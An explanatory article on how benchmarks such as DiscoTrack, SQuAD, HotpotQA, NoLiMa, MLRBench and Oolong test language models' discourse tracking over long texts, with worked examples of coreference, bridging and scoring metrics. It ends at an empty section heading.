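# Testing whether language models track discourse across long documents

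## What discourse tracking is and how it is measured

Discourse tracking is the ability to combine information from several sentences or speaker turns and so work out what a text as a whole conveys. People do it whenever they read a story or follow a meeting. To find out how well language models do it (programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language), researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Three short sentences contain most of what these benchmarks test:

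> Kim pushed Mary. She fell. Jamie called the school, and the nurse came.

The passage is adapted from a sample text in *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025), a benchmark for discourse tracking. A model can answer the question "Who called the school?" by copying "Jamie" from the third sentence. This is extraction-style question answering, which means finding the part of a text, often one sentence, that states the answer. Bu and her co-authors argue that most benchmarks still mainly reward this skill.

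The answers to four other questions about Kim and Mary can't be copied from the passage. The first is who matters most. It is probably Mary, since she falls and the nurse presumably comes for her. The second is how often the passage mentions Mary. It does so twice, once by name and once as "She", but no sentence gives that total. The third is why and when she fell. She fell because Kim pushed her, and after the push, though neither "because" nor "then" appears. The fourth is whose nurse came. It was the school's, but although "school" and "nurse" appear in the same sentence, the reader has to infer that the nurse works at the school.

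### The terms

A mention is an expression, such as a name, a noun phrase or a pronoun, that refers to something. The passage has six mentions: "Kim", "Mary", "She", "Jamie", "the school" and "the nurse". An entity is the person, thing, place or idea that one or more mentions refer to. The passage has five entities, because "Mary" and "She" refer to the same person. The relation between those two mentions is called coreference. "She" is an anaphor, an expression whose interpretation depends on earlier text, and "Mary" is its antecedent, the earlier expression it depends on.

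Grammatically, "She" could also refer to Kim. Readers choose Mary because a push explains a fall. *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) discusses a well-known pair of similar sentences, in which a city council denies demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence". Changing the verb changes the referent of "they" from the council to the demonstrators. Working out what a pronoun refers to can therefore require working out how two statements are related.

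A discourse relation is a link in meaning between two stretches of text. "Kim pushed Mary" and "She fell" are linked by two relations, cause and sequence in time. A connective is a word or phrase that marks a relation, and these two sentences have none, so both relations are implicit. The "and" before "the nurse came" is a weak connective because it adds a second event without marking whether the nurse came because Jamie called. Readers look for relations even where the writer has provided none. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Discourse Coherence*, pair a sentence about a man taking a train from Paris to Istanbul with one about his liking spinach, and note that a reader may start to wonder whether France has a spinach shortage.

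An entity state is what is true of an entity at a given point in a text. After the second sentence Mary is on the ground, although no word in the passage gives her position. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) give a clearer example in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, where someone takes a key out of a box that held only a key, and readers know at once that the box is empty.

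Salience is how prominent or important an entity is compared with the others in the text. Mary is mentioned most often, but a reader could reasonably rank Kim first because her push starts the events. Wording gives some evidence of salience, since writers tend to introduce an entity with a full name or description and switch to shorter forms, especially pronouns, once it is prominent in the reader's mind.

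Bridging is understanding a newly mentioned entity through a different entity mentioned earlier. Here, "the nurse" is the bridging anaphor and "the school" is its antecedent. Unlike in coreference, the two refer to different things. (Jurafsky and Martin use "anaphor" only for a mention that corefers with an earlier one, but bridging researchers use it more broadly.) "The school" itself arguably needs a bridge too, since readers take it to be the one Kim and Mary attend.

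### The reader's model of the text

The linguistic idea behind the tests goes back at least to 1969, when Lauri Karttunen's *Discourse Referents* described a machine that reads a text, keeps a file of what it learns about each individual, and then answers questions. Karttunen thought the machine was impractical at the time and studied one ability it would need, which was recognising when a text introduces a new individual. His examples show that matching words is not enough. "It is black" makes sense after "I have a car" but not after "I don't have a car". Both of those sentences contain "a car", but only the first introduces a car for the machine to keep a file on.

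In 1982 Irene Heim turned the files into a rule, which Fraurud quotes in *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse* (1990). An indefinite phrase such as "a nurse" starts a new card, and a definite phrase such as "the nurse" updates an old card that fits. Zeevat explains in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief* that the image comes from historians' practice of keeping cross-referenced cards. The last clause of Kim and Mary's passage doesn't fit the rule, because "the nurse" is definite and no nurse has a card yet. Heim's solution was a repair step called accommodation, in which the reader adds enough to the file to make the phrase acceptable. Here the reader would add a card for the nurse with a cross-reference to the school.

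Fraurud doubted that such phrases are exceptions in need of repair. She analysed eleven Swedish non-fiction texts, totalling 10,355 words, and found that 454 of the 745 phrases built on a definite noun (61%) were first mentions. She counted every possible case of coreference as coreference, which would tend to lower the number of first mentions. Some of these first mentions don't involve bridging, because they name things every reader already knows of. She also found that 929 of 1,224 indefinite phrases introduced something the text never mentioned again. This is relevant to salience because it suggests that a reader has to notice which few new things will be important later.

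Hans Kamp had meanwhile worked out a formal version, Discourse Representation Theory, which he published in 1981. The account of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) uses a farmer and a donkey, but Kim and Mary will serve. The hearer's record has two parts: a list of individuals, and a list of conditions on them. After the first sentence it reads

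[k, m : Kim(k), Mary(m), pushed(k, m)]

"She fell" contributes [z : fell(z)], where z still needs an antecedent. The hearer merges the two records and sets z equal to m, which gives

[k, m : Kim(k), Mary(m), pushed(k, m), fell(m)]

Setting z equal to k would produce an equally well-formed record in which Kim fell. Nothing inside the brackets rules this out, so readers rely on their sense of cause and effect to reject it.

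This theory is about human readers. If a language model answers every question about Mary correctly, its answers are consistent with keeping such a record but do not establish that it keeps one. Drożdż and Heilbron, who test models on short stories, say their own work has the same limit, because scoring a model's output cannot identify the method that produced it.

### Checking that an item needs tracking

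A question that seems to test discourse tracking can have an easier way to reach the answer. Three checks catch most of these questions.

An item doesn't test discourse tracking if a reader who is shown each sentence of the text alone can answer it from one of them, however long the document is. Tests that hide a fact in a very long text require the model to search, but not to combine information unless they also scatter the parts of the answer. The same check applies to tasks in discourse benchmarks. For example, in one DiscoTrack task the model marks connectives in a single sentence.

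The nurse question is a borderline case. Answering it requires an inference, but only a short one, because "school" and "nurse" both appear in the last sentence. A stricter test would put more text between the two words.

Removing intervening text can show whether a system uses it or is hindered by it. Suppose a story has put Mary on the ground and continues, "Mary got up. Jamie gave her a coat." The correct answer to "Is Mary on the ground?" is no, but it becomes yes if "Mary got up" is removed. A system that gives the same answer both times is not using the update. Removing irrelevant text leaves the correct answer unchanged, so if the score rises, the system's difficulty was length or distraction.

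A related shortcut is to name the last place mentioned. Drożdż and Heilbron guard against it by moving several objects within one story and asking about objects from different points in it, so the last-named place is often wrong. An influential 2021 study reported that entity states could be decoded from a model's internal activity, but by Drożdż and Heilbron's account, later work traced most of the reported accuracy to trivial cases.

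**Does world knowledge alone give the answer?** One way to check is to ask the question without the text. Schools have nurses, so a system that has never seen the passage could guess whose nurse came. Bridging always draws on this kind of knowledge, so an item can rely on it as long as the item also needs the text. Another check is to change "school" to "hospital" in the passage, which makes "the hospital's" the correct answer. A system that still answers "the school's" was guessing.

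Another method is to make the usual associations useless. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced ordinary objects in their stories with invented words such as "pothlard" and with improbable things such as a volcano or silence, which the character then puts away in a drawer or a bag. Average accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the ordinary version, even though the models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10^17 times lower than the originals.

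### Reading a score

Accuracy is the share of items a system gets right, and it means little unless it is compared with the score that guessing would earn. Guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions with balanced answers and about 6% on questions with 17 options.

In DiscoTrack results from October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, working zero-shot (without worked examples in the prompt), scored 54.2% at choosing the more salient of two entities and 48.0% at naming the relation between two stretches of text from a list of 17. The lower score is much better evidence of ability, because a random guess is far less likely to be right with 17 options than with two. The salience task has 500 items, so the margin of error around 54.2% runs from roughly 50% to 59%, and GPT-5 may have done little better than guessing on that task.

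Besides guessing at random, a system can use the simple strategy of always giving the most common answer. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs of mentions corefer, and three systems answer "yes" or "no" to whether each pair corefers. One always answers "no", another always answers "yes", and the third answers "yes" 25 times and is right in 15 of those cases.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
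|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 0 |
| "Yes" 25 times, 15 right | 85% | 60% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The working system's accuracy is only five points higher than that of a system that doesn't use the text, but precision and recall show the difference more clearly. Precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that are right, here 15 of 25. Recall is the share of the true pairs that the system found, here 15 of 20. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays closer to the lower figure, so a system cannot make up for poor precision by answering "yes" to everything.

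A system that always answers "yes" still gets an F1 of 0.33 on this set. If half the pairs coreferred, it would score 0.67, the same as the working system above. Like accuracy, F1 needs to be compared with a constant-answer baseline on the same data. When there are many labels, researchers often report macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

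Cohen's kappa corrects for chance directly. It measures agreement between two sets of labels, usually from two human annotators, as

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa treats the working system as one annotator and the correct answers as the other. They agree on 85 of 100 pairs. If each gave its answers at random but kept its own proportions, both would choose "yes" on 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of pairs and "no" on 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, so they would be expected to agree on 65%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. Both constant systems get 0.

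In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio survey measures related to kappa, such as Scott's pi, which pools the two annotators' proportions before computing chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio suggest that weighted measures, which treat some disagreements as worse than others, may suit many language tasks better, but concede that the resulting values are harder to interpret.

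### Why human agreement matters

Agreement between people matters first for the gold annotation, the labels that a benchmark treats as correct. If two careful annotators reach a kappa of only 0.57 with each other, a model that reaches 0.57 with one of them agrees with her as well as the other annotator does, and much of the remaining disagreement may be a matter of opinion.

Even the number of times a passage mentions someone depends on the rules for what counts as a mention. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook passage about Victoria Chen, a finance chief who becomes her company's president, contains four mentions of her under their rules. Those rules exclude descriptions such as "CFO of Megabucks Banking", which appears beside her name, and "the company's president", which states what she became. Including the first gives five mentions, and including both gives six. A model that answers "six"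 may have tracked Chen perfectly but followed a different convention.

To measure how well people do on the finished test, Bu and colleagues had two annotators solve 30 English items from each task. The annotators beat every model on every task but had a perfect score on none. They did worst at supplying a missing connective, where several words may fit. With only 30 items per task, each item is worth more than three percentage points, so small gaps between people and models are weak evidence of a real difference.

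Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people to read their stories about moved objects. Participants averaged 75.3% when they had to write down where an object ended up and 79.3% when they chose between two options. A model that scored 80% would therefore be about level with people, even though it missed a fifth of the questions. Participants had at most 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond, and the averages exclude anyone who scored below 50% on the task. People who could take notes and had no time limit would presumably do better.

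## Tests that ask a model to find a fact in a long text

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known benchmark for extraction-style question answering. Online workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text from the accompanying passage. For example, the answer to "Where did Tesla return to in 1873?" is "Smiljan", from the sentence "In 1873, Tesla returned to his birthtown, Smiljan." A typical system of the time scored every word in the passage both as a possible start and as a possible end of the answer, then returned the stretch that scored best.

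SQuAD applies F1 to the words of an answer. If the correct answer is "Smiljan" and a system replies "his birthtown, Smiljan", its recall is 100% because it found the one correct word, but its precision is 33% because only one of its three words is right. Its F1 is therefore 50%. Rajpurkar and colleagues' own model had an F1 of 51.0%, compared with 86.8% for people. Within two years, a system called DCN+ reached 83.1%.

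In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) examined how much of a passage SQuAD questions require. They judged 49 of 50 randomly chosen questions answerable, and 45 of those 49 (92%) needed only one sentence. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. When they trained and tested DCN+ on only the sentence that contained the answer, its F1 rose slightly, to 85.1%.

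The few questions that needed more text often involved discourse. To answer "What did Tesla Electric Light & Manufacturing do?", a reader has to link two mentions of the business, because the passage names it in one sentence and describes its work in the next, calling it only "The company".

Longer documents don't necessarily produce more questions that depend on several sentences. Documents in the TriviaQA benchmark average 488 sentences, compared with five in SQuAD, but Min and colleagues found that one or two sentences were enough to answer 95% of the TriviaQA questions they judged answerable.

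### Questions written to need two paragraphs

The question writers for HotpotQA, a 2018 benchmark, tried to write questions that require combining information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The designers mixed those paragraphs with eight irrelevant ones. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can answer without the paragraph about the reserve.

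Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, showed that questions meant to require combining paragraphs can often be answered from just one. They built a model that reads each paragraph separately and has no way to combine them. It scored an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system in their comparison. They also tested people on 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity. Readers who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4, and a different group who saw only one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs scored 82.1.

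Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 required several steps. In 35, as with the bonobo, the irrelevant paragraphs contained no other answer of the right type. In 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer. When they replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones chosen to fool their model, its F1 fell to 46.8, but retraining on similar material brought it back up to 60.1.

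The single-paragraph model did worse on HotpotQA's comparison questions, scoring little better than chance. These include questions such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", which require a fact about each person. A later benchmark, *MuSiQue* (2021), chains simple questions so that the answer to one identifies what the next is about, and includes only chains that require this connection.

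### Needles in haystacks

Once models could accept very long inputs, researchers wanted to know whether they could use all of the text. They measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most popular test is the needle in a haystack, which works like this:

1. The tester writes one sentence, the needle. An example would be "The school nurse keeps the spare key in a blue teapot."
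2. The tester inserts the needle into unrelated filler text, the haystack.
3. The model receives the whole text and a question, such as "Where does the school nurse keep the spare key?"
4. The tester repeats this with longer haystacks and with the needle at different depths, and records the accuracy for each combination.

The question repeats nearly all of the needle's words, and nothing else in the haystack is about a nurse or a key. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test on whole novels, says the method's weaknesses include this mismatch between the needle and its surroundings, short evidence, and an artificial task. The item also fails the single-sentence check because the needle alone gives the answer.

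The basic version is also too easy for current models. *SCOUT* (2026) reports near-perfect results on it for models including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, and warns that such results wrongly suggest that long inputs are a solved problem. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), the strongest models also have little room left to improve on RULER, a 2024 extension with several needles and some other artificial tasks.

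*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) makes the search harder by using needles and questions that share few words. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't mention Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. A harder version of the question asks about Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

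Most of the models in the study scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short inputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 98.1% at 1,000 tokens to 69.7% at 32,000. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 42.7% at 32,000 tokens, but 98.5% at that length when the question repeated the wording of the hidden fact. That control is the study's most useful result because it shows that the model could handle the length when it had words to match.

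Small models still do badly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. It scored 86.4% and 77.0% on a simpler question-answering task in the same study. These results provide little evidence about the largest models.

NoLiMa makes the search harder but barely tests discourse, because the extra step draws on general knowledge and the model still needs only Yuki's sentence from the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version that comes closer to testing discourse by adding a second needle that states the missing link. In one variant, this second needle contradicts world knowledge. In Yuki's case, it might say that the Semper Opera House is in Oslo. To answer a question about Oslo correctly, a model would have to combine the two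 sentences, because it couldn't have learned the link in training. The benchmark also requires models to cite the needles they used.

### Chaining facts in seven languages

MLRBench, from *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model can combine several facts scattered through a long text. It adapts bAbI, a 2015 set of very simple stories made of sentences such as "John took the football to the garden". MLRBench spreads a story's sentences through filler, in their original order, to make texts of up to 128,000 tokens. It has the same 1,000 questions at eight lengths in each of seven languages (English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese).

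Some questions can be answered from a single stated fact. Others require combining several facts, such as "Where was the football before the garden?", which requires working out who had the football and where that person went. Others require the model to count or list things, or to recognise that the text doesn't give enough information to answer.

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The table gives its accuracy in English, first with a prompt to reason step by step, and then when it received only the 100 sentences that a retrieval program found most similar to the question.

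| Task (English) | Step by step, 16,000 tokens | Step by step, 128,000 | With retrieval, 16,000 | With retrieval, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one stated fact | 76% | 42% | 79% | 70% |
| Chain several facts | 30% | 8% | 19% | 16% |
| Count | 34% | 12% | 34% | 16% |
| List | 34% | 28% | 52% | 46% |

With step-by-step prompting at 128,000 tokens, chaining accuracy was 10% or lower in every language, while accuracy on single facts ranged from 14% in Arabic to 42% in English.

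The English figures only partly support Hengle and colleagues' conclusion that long inputs hurt reasoning more than retrieval. Between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, scores fell by 73% for chaining facts and 45% for finding single facts, but the drop in percentage points was larger for single facts (34 against 22). The figures show more clearly that chaining was much harder at every length. Even with no filler, the best prompting method averaged only 59.8% across tasks and languages, so much of the difficulty is unrelated to length.

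The type of filler affected accuracy only slightly. In a test on inputs of up to 12,000 tokens, accuracy averaged 72% with filler that resembled the story sentences and 75% with random noise. Hengle and colleagues couldn't afford to run commercial models, but two other small models they tested, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, showed the same decline with length.

### Adding up a long text

A model can pass a chaining test by finding three or four sentences. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) uses questions meant to depend on most of the input. Half of the benchmark, Oolong-synth, joins hundreds or thousands of short items, such as app reviews or news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The questions ask, for example, which label is most common, how many items have a certain label, or how the proportions changed after a certain date. The labels aren't in the text, so the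 model has to classify each item, for example as a positive or negative review, and then total the results. Numerical answers earn partial credit, such as 0.75 for being off by one and 0.56 for being off by two.

The other half, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons. Episodes average 55,000 tokens. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and the correct answers come from counts that fans made by hand. To check that models hadn't memorised the fans' figures, Bertsch and colleagues asked 100 questions without supplying the transcripts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about three right.

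| Model | Oolong-synth, 8,000 tokens | Oolong-synth, 128,000 | Oolong-real, one episode | Oolong-real, three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Bertsch and colleagues then gave some models the correct label for every item, leaving them only to select and count the right ones. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in selecting and counting rather than in classification.

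Some of the lost points come from questions that models didn't answer. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the Oolong-synth questions, often calling the rest impossible, but got 52.8% of its attempts right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of questions at that length because it reached its output limit while reasoning.

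Newer models do better, especially with tools. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 64% on 50 Oolong-synth questions at 128,000 tokens when it read the text directly. It scored between 70% and 86% in various agentic harnesses, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a fine-tuned system that splits the work among agents, each seeing at most 8,000 tokens. On documents longer than 40,000 tokens, it matched GPT-5.4 reading the full text.

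Such gains are possible because Oolong-synth is easy to divide. Each review means the same thing whatever surrounds it, so a system can label the reviews one at a time and compute the total with a short program. The reviews are dated, so they could be shuffled without changing any answer, which is usually not true of the sentences in a story. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that Oolong-synth can be broken up like this, and included the transcripts partly for that reason. On the transcripts, a simple system that let GPT-5 search for relevant lines and run code scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 reading the whole text.

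### Does finding a fact show integration?

Hengle and colleagues argue that a model that can retrieve separate facts may still be unable to combine them, and one of their results supports this. At 32,000 tokens, their better retrieval program found 34.5% of the relevant sentences when it could pick 20, and 90.5% when it could pick 300. Yet Llama's average accuracy across languages was 35.1% with 20 sentences and 33.3% with 300. The longer selections also contained more filler, though, and Hengle and colleagues report some gains on the longest inputs.

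*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) provides further support from a test that involves no discourse. The test gave models lists of random letter strings, each list about 128,000 tokens long. Each list contained exactly one run of strings that met certain conditions. Most models did much worse when asked for all such runs than when asked for any one, even though the correct answer was the same. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can evidently find a matching run without reliably checking the rest of the list. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the exception, and did better when asked for all runs.

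GPT-5.2 does very well on a needle-style test that requires retrieving one of several similar passages from a long conversation, but it scores far below GPT-5 on Oolong-synth. Most of that gap comes from questions GPT-5.2 declined to attempt, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

Needle tests measure a skill that discourse tracking needs, since a model can't connect two sentences if it misses one of them. A model that fails these tests will probably fail harder tests on texts of the same length. Search remains a problem even for strong models. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests question answering over long documents with visual evidence, on models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Even the best results with every page supplied were 2.3 to 4.8 points lower than results with only the right pages.

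The reply also makes low scores harder to interpret. If a model gets a chaining question wrong at 128,000 tokens, it may have missed a sentence or combined the sentences badly. Running each item again with only the relevant sentences separates the two explanations, because the model then has almost nothing to search. MLRBench's condition without filler comes close to this, and Llama still got about two in five questions wrong. The method doesn't suit discourse questions that have no small set of relevant sentences, such as who matters most in a story, which depends on the whole text.

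### What the harder tests leave out

If the passage about Kim and Mary were spread through 100,000 tokens of other events, a needle test could include "Who called the school?" and an Oolong-style test could include "How many people made phone calls?" None of the tests above includes questions like the others about the passage, which were who matters most, why Mary fell, and whose nurse came.

MLRBench comes closest to testing whether a model can tell why things happen, because its chains depend on the order of events. But bAbI's sentences state each event directly and usually name the characters, so the model rarely has to work out who "she" is or infer an unstated cause.

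In the *Critical Role* transcripts, players drift between chatting, discussing the rules and speaking in character, and sometimes revise an event after it has happened. A model may need much earlier turns to interpret a remark. But most of the questions require counting rolls and spells or working out their frequencies, which is a different task from counting the mentions of one character. A wrong total doesn't show whether the model misread a joke as a spell, overlooked a revision or lost count.

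*LongSocialBench* (2026) tests understanding of online discussion threads more directly. With the full thread in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0% and GPT-5 58.3%. Step-by-step prompting raised these averages to 66.7% and 60.8%.

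## DiscoTrack: eleven tasks built from annotated texts

Bu and colleagues designed DiscoTrack around the questions that those tests leave out. They released it in October 2025 and last revised their paper on 8 November 2025. The benchmark has 11 tasks in four modules: salience, entity tracking, discourse relations and bridging. It has about 23,400 items in 12 languages, with about 4,200 in English and the rest in Chinese, Czech, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Turkish.

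Bu and her co-authors took texts that linguists had already annotated and turned the annotations into questions with known answers, because writing that many questions about whole texts by hand would take a very long time.

### From annotation to question

Much of the English material comes from GUM, a freely available corpus (a collection of texts prepared for research) that includes both speech and writing. GUM has 237 documents and 233,926 words, according to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026).

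The salience questions ask which of two entities is more salient. Each GUM document has five summaries, and an entity gets one point for every summary that mentions it. If Kim and Mary's story were a GUM document, and all five summaries mentioned Mary but only two mentioned Jamie, the correct answer would be Mary. Bu and colleagues excluded entities with no points from these pairs because the comparisons would have been too easy.

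The entity-tracking questions come from CorefUD, which puts coreference corpora from many languages into one format. Annotators have grouped the mentions in each text that refer to the same entity. Some questions ask how often a text mentions an entity, which is the size of its group, or which entity the text mentions most, which is the one with the largest group. Others are yes-or-no questions about whether two mentions refer to the same entity. To make these hard, Bu and colleagues ran an automatic coreference system on the texts and built the "no" items from the wrong antecedents it rated most likely.

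DiscoTrack's main source for discourse relations is DISRPT, a set of corpora assembled for a series of competitions. The corpora follow different theories of discourse and contain more than 300 relation types, according to *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025). DISRPT's 2025 edition maps these types onto 17 labels, which DiscoTrack adopts.

The bridging questions use the test portion of GUMBridge, a corpus in which annotators linked each bridging anaphor to its antecedent and labelled the type of link. Levine and Zeldes (2026) report in *LLMBridge* that the whole corpus has about 5,700 such links in 24 genres.

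An answer in words needs a rule for what counts as a match. If a text's most frequently mentioned entity appears as "President Obama" and "he", DiscoTrack accepts "President Obama" but rejects "he". It also rejects "Obama" unless the text uses that form by itself.

| Task | Form of the answer | Random guessing | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the three most salient entities | Three names | Below 10% | English only |
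| Choose the more salient of two entities | One of two names | 50% | English only |
| Name the entity mentioned most often | A name | About 3% | 8 |
| Count the mentions of an entity | A number, from 1 to 20 | 5% | 8 |
| Decide whether two mentions corefer | Yes or no | 50% | 8 |
| Name the relation between two stretches of text | One of 17 labels | 6% | 12 |
| Mark the connectives in a sentence | The sentence with brackets added, or "no explicit connective" | Close to 0 | 9 |
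| Supply a missing connective | A word from a list, or "no implicit connective" | A few per cent at most | 7 |
| Detect a bridging anaphor | Yes or no | 50% | English only |
| Name the type of bridging link | One of 11 types, also scored by broad group | 9% (type), 25% (group) | English only |
| Find the antecedent of a bridging anaphor | A phrase from the text | Close to 0 | English only |

The figures for naming entities are estimates. Novák and colleagues found that the average GUM document has 39 entities with at least two mentions, so a system picking one at random would name the most-mentioned entity about 3% of the time.

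Both salience tasks and all three bridging tasks exist only in English. The salience tasks are English-only because almost all research on extracting salient entities has been in English. Only the task of naming relations covers all 12 languages.

### What an average of 44 means

Bu and colleagues tested five models zero-shot and few-shot (with a few worked examples in the prompt). The table gives the average over all tasks for both settings, then separate few-shot averages for the five English-only tasks and the six multilingual ones.

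| Model | All tasks, zero-shot | All tasks, few-shot | English-only tasks, few-shot | Multilingual tasks, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-XL | 19.4 | 16.1 | 20.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 36.8 | 15.5 |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 25.9 | 27.0 | 38.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5 | 40.2 | 44.3 | 51.8 | 36.9 |

GPT-5's 44.3 is the mean of 12 numbers because the bridging-type task is scored twice, once for the exact type and once for the broad group. Random guessing in the right format on every task would average about 17, with most of that coming from the three tasks that have only two possible answers.

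When classifying bridging links into broad groups, mT0-XL with examples and Aya-Expanse with and without them scored exactly 47.03%, almost certainly because they chose the same common group every time. Allowing for such strategies raises the guessing floor to about 20, roughly mT0-XL's overall score. If the floor is 17, GPT-5 scored about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

How much each task adds to the average also has little to do with skill. With few-shot prompting, GPT-5 detected bridging anaphors 54.3% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, which adds 4.5 points to its average. It gave the exact number of mentions in 8.1% of cases across languages, also slightly better than guessing, but this adds only 0.7 points. A count that is off by one scores zero in DiscoTrack but would score 0.75 in Oolong.

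GPT-5 leads GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, by only about two points, and the whole lead comes from the English-only tasks. On the six multilingual tasks, their few-shot averages are 36.9 and 36.8, which is surprising given how much the models differ in ability elsewhere. One explanation is that many of the lost points depend on the annotators' conventions, such as which of two similar labels to prefer, and a more capable model can't infer a convention that nobody has explained to it. Consistent with this, Li and Carenini found that small models trained on the labelled DISRPT relations scored about 20 points higher than much larger models working from instructions. However, training may also have improved the small models' grasp of the relations themselves.

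### When worked examples lowered scores

Adding examples to the prompt usually helped, and raised GPT-5's overall average by about four points. The clearest exception is naming relations, where GPT-5 fell from 48.0% to 38.4% and did worse in all 12 languages. A few examples can't illustrate all 17 labels, so they may have steered GPT-5 towards the labels they showed. Bu and colleagues suggest that longer prompts distract smaller models, but that doesn't explain the drop in GPT-5, which isn't small.

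Some drops reflect a failure to answer in the right form. When mT0-XL had to choose the more salient of two entities, adding examples lowered its score from 54.2% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two names would score about 50%, so mT0-XL must have mostly stopped giving a usable answer.

Gains can also be misleading. GPT-5's average on the yes-or-no coreference task rose from 60.7% to 73.2% with examples, but more than half of that rise came from French, where its score jumped from 19.6% to 75.8%. The French items seem badly unbalanced. With examples, Aya-Expanse scored exactly 50.0% in English, Polish, Czech and Russian but 93.8% in French, as we would expect if it gave the same answer to every question. If that is what happened, about 94% of the French items have the same correct answer, and a system that always gave that answer would beat GPT-5's French score.

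### Scores in other languages

Models usually do best in English, which dominates their training data. The averages Bu and colleagues print for GPT-5 without examples seem to show the opposite, with 33.2 in English and 34.3 in the other languages on the six multilingual tasks. But the average for all languages together is given as 35.2, which can't be right if both parts are lower. GPT-5's English scores on the six tasks average 38.9, so it did better in English after all. (The same row gives GPT-5's average on the English-only tasks as 41.17, but the scores behind it average 45.17.)

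The pattern reverses on some individual tasks. Without examples, GPT-5 named the most-mentioned entity correctly in 70.4% of Czech texts, 58.7% of Russian texts and 57.2% of Spanish texts, but only 37.2% of English ones. Bu and colleagues suspect that English is harder here because its texts include transcribed speech, while the texts in the other languages are all written. But they note that the Turkish and German texts are also written, and scores on them were lower than on English.

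Text length doesn't explain the pattern either. Judging by Novák and colleagues' figures, the Russian documents in CorefUD average about 865 words and those in its larger German corpus about 190, yet GPT-5 did more than twice as well on Russian as on German.

The corpora also differ in what counts as a mention. Czech, Polish, Spanish and Turkish writers often leave out a pronoun when the verb makes it clear. Novák and colleagues explain that CorefUD inserts an invisible placeholder for the missing pronoun, which can corefer with other mentions. If DiscoTrack's counts include the placeholders, a model that correctly counts every visible mention will get the wrong total. This could explain part of GPT-5's poor counting in Czech (2.6% right) and Spanish (4.5%), but not all of it, because GPT-5 scored only 4.8% in Russian, where the corpus has no placeholders.

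### People and models on the same 30 items

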